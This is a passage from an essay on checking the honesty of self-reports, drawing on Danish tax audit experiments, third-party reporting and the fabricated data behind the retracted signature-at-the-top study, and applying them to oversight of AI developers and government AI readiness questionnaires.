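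Repeat measurements can also check only claims that are measurable. A second team can rerun a developer's test on the same version of a model, although the score may depend on how hard each team tries to get the model to perform. But the team can't measure whether the safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk. Duflo and colleagues could measure pollution at the end of their experiment, but nobody can yet measure whether an honest AI audit has prevented a catastrophe.

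The idea may be easier to apply to ministries than it looks, because outsiders can sample answers instead of countries. UNESCO could choose a second consultant, paid by a donor, to check a random fifth of a country's answers to the readiness questionnaire without warning. Such checks would work well for questions about whether a law exists or how many complaints an ombudsman received, but badly for questions about whether people trust the ombudsman.

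### Danish taxpayers and what others had already reported

A tax return is a self-report that affects how much tax the filer pays. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

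Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority, while people with their own businesses report much of their income themselves. According to the working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%.

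The study's title refers to two explanations for this low rate, that Danes may be unusually honest or that they may have few chances to cheat. The results favour the second. An employee who earned 400,000 kroner gains little by declaring 300,000, because the tax authority already has the employer's figure and the chance of detection is close to 100%. A plumber who takes cash is much less likely to be caught, and so has more to gain from underreporting. The earlier audits and the threatening letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion left to deter.

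The experiment randomly assigned the audits and letters but not the kind of income people had, so some of the difference between 0.3% and 37% may reflect the kind of people who choose to run a business. This is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. Auditors also can't find all undeclared cash, so the true rate for self-reported income was probably higher than 37%.

Outsiders also know some facts about AI developers. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer rented, which could help a regulator check whether a model crossed the legal threshold for training. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion into its systems regardless of what OpenAI chose to report. If outsiders sent such information directly to a regulator, a developer would gain little by leaving it out of its own report.

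Third-party reporting works in Denmark partly because an employer has little reason to help its staff evade tax. Cloud companies have closer ties to AI developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. When a developer runs a safety test in private and never mentions it, only the employees who ran it have a record. On such internal matters, developers are less like an employee than like a self-employed plumber, whose income no employer reports.

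Governments leave more records. Courts count cases, parliaments approve budgets and procurement offices publish contracts. An assessor who wants to know whether a ministry has funded its AI regulator can look up the budget before reading the ministry's answer. This works best in countries where the records are public and kept by bodies independent of the ministry. Where one government office controls all of these bodies, the records may just repeat the ministry's answer.

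### The signature at the top of the form

A small change to the form would be a much cheaper way to make people more honest, if it worked. A 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* claimed that people lie less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the end, as is usual, supposedly because this reminds them of their morals before they have a chance to cheat. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies. In the field experiment, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, which could have raised their premiums.

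Governments around the world put effort into applying the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. The original paper's five authors were all on the team. In one study, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and got more lottery tickets for a higher total. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76, and those who didn't reported 14.48. Both groups exaggerated, and the difference between them was not significant.

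The most direct test repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people. Participants solved number puzzles and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. In the original, signing at the top instead of the bottom lowered the claimed scores by about one standard deviation, a very large effect for such a small change. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Kristal and colleagues also mention a test by a British local authority that compared the two positions on real forms and found no significant difference.

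They also published the original insurance data. The two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which suggested that customers had not been assigned at random. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who it was. Customers in the data were just as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 1,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. People often round large numbers, and the earlier odometer readings included many round ones, but the later readings had no more than chance would produce. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and were near-copies of the other half. The journal retracted the paper the same year. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later examined the data from the first laboratory experiment.

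How the fabrication was discovered is more useful for oversight than the original claim. In both Gujarat and the insurance file, the false numbers were distributed differently from real ones, and anyone with the full data could see it. AI developers usually publish only a few summary scores. A single score of 0.528 has no distribution to check, but a reader might learn a good deal from the thousands of individual test answers behind it. Even then, a careful forger could add some rounding and avoid sharp cut-offs, so clean-looking data would not prove that a developer had been honest.

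The evidence is mixed on whether signing a declaration is better than signing nothing, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about it. *Digital signatures* (2020) reports two experiments in which no form of signature had any effect. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a chance to sign an oath to tell the truth reduced the share of dishonest messages in a laboratory game from 56% to 41%, though the difference was only borderline significant. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* describes seven larger, preregistered studies. The researchers concluded that written oaths might reduce dishonesty, but the effect was small.

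Even a reliable effect of this kind might not transfer to a ministry or an AI laboratory. Most participants in these experiments were deciding alone whether to cheat for small sums. A developer's report passes through engineers, managers and lawyers, each of whom can make it slightly more flattering without feeling that they have lied, and the person who signs it may not know which parts are wrong. The Hiroshima questionnaire's tick box, where companies confirm that their answers are truthful, probably does little by itself to make those answers more honest.

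A signature can also have legal consequences, which the experiments on where to place it weren't designed to test. An executive who can lose their job or be prosecuted for knowingly certifying a false report has a good reason to question the engineers before signing. In the original calculation, this personal liability raises the penalty for the person who makes the decision, who might otherwise let shareholders pay the fine.
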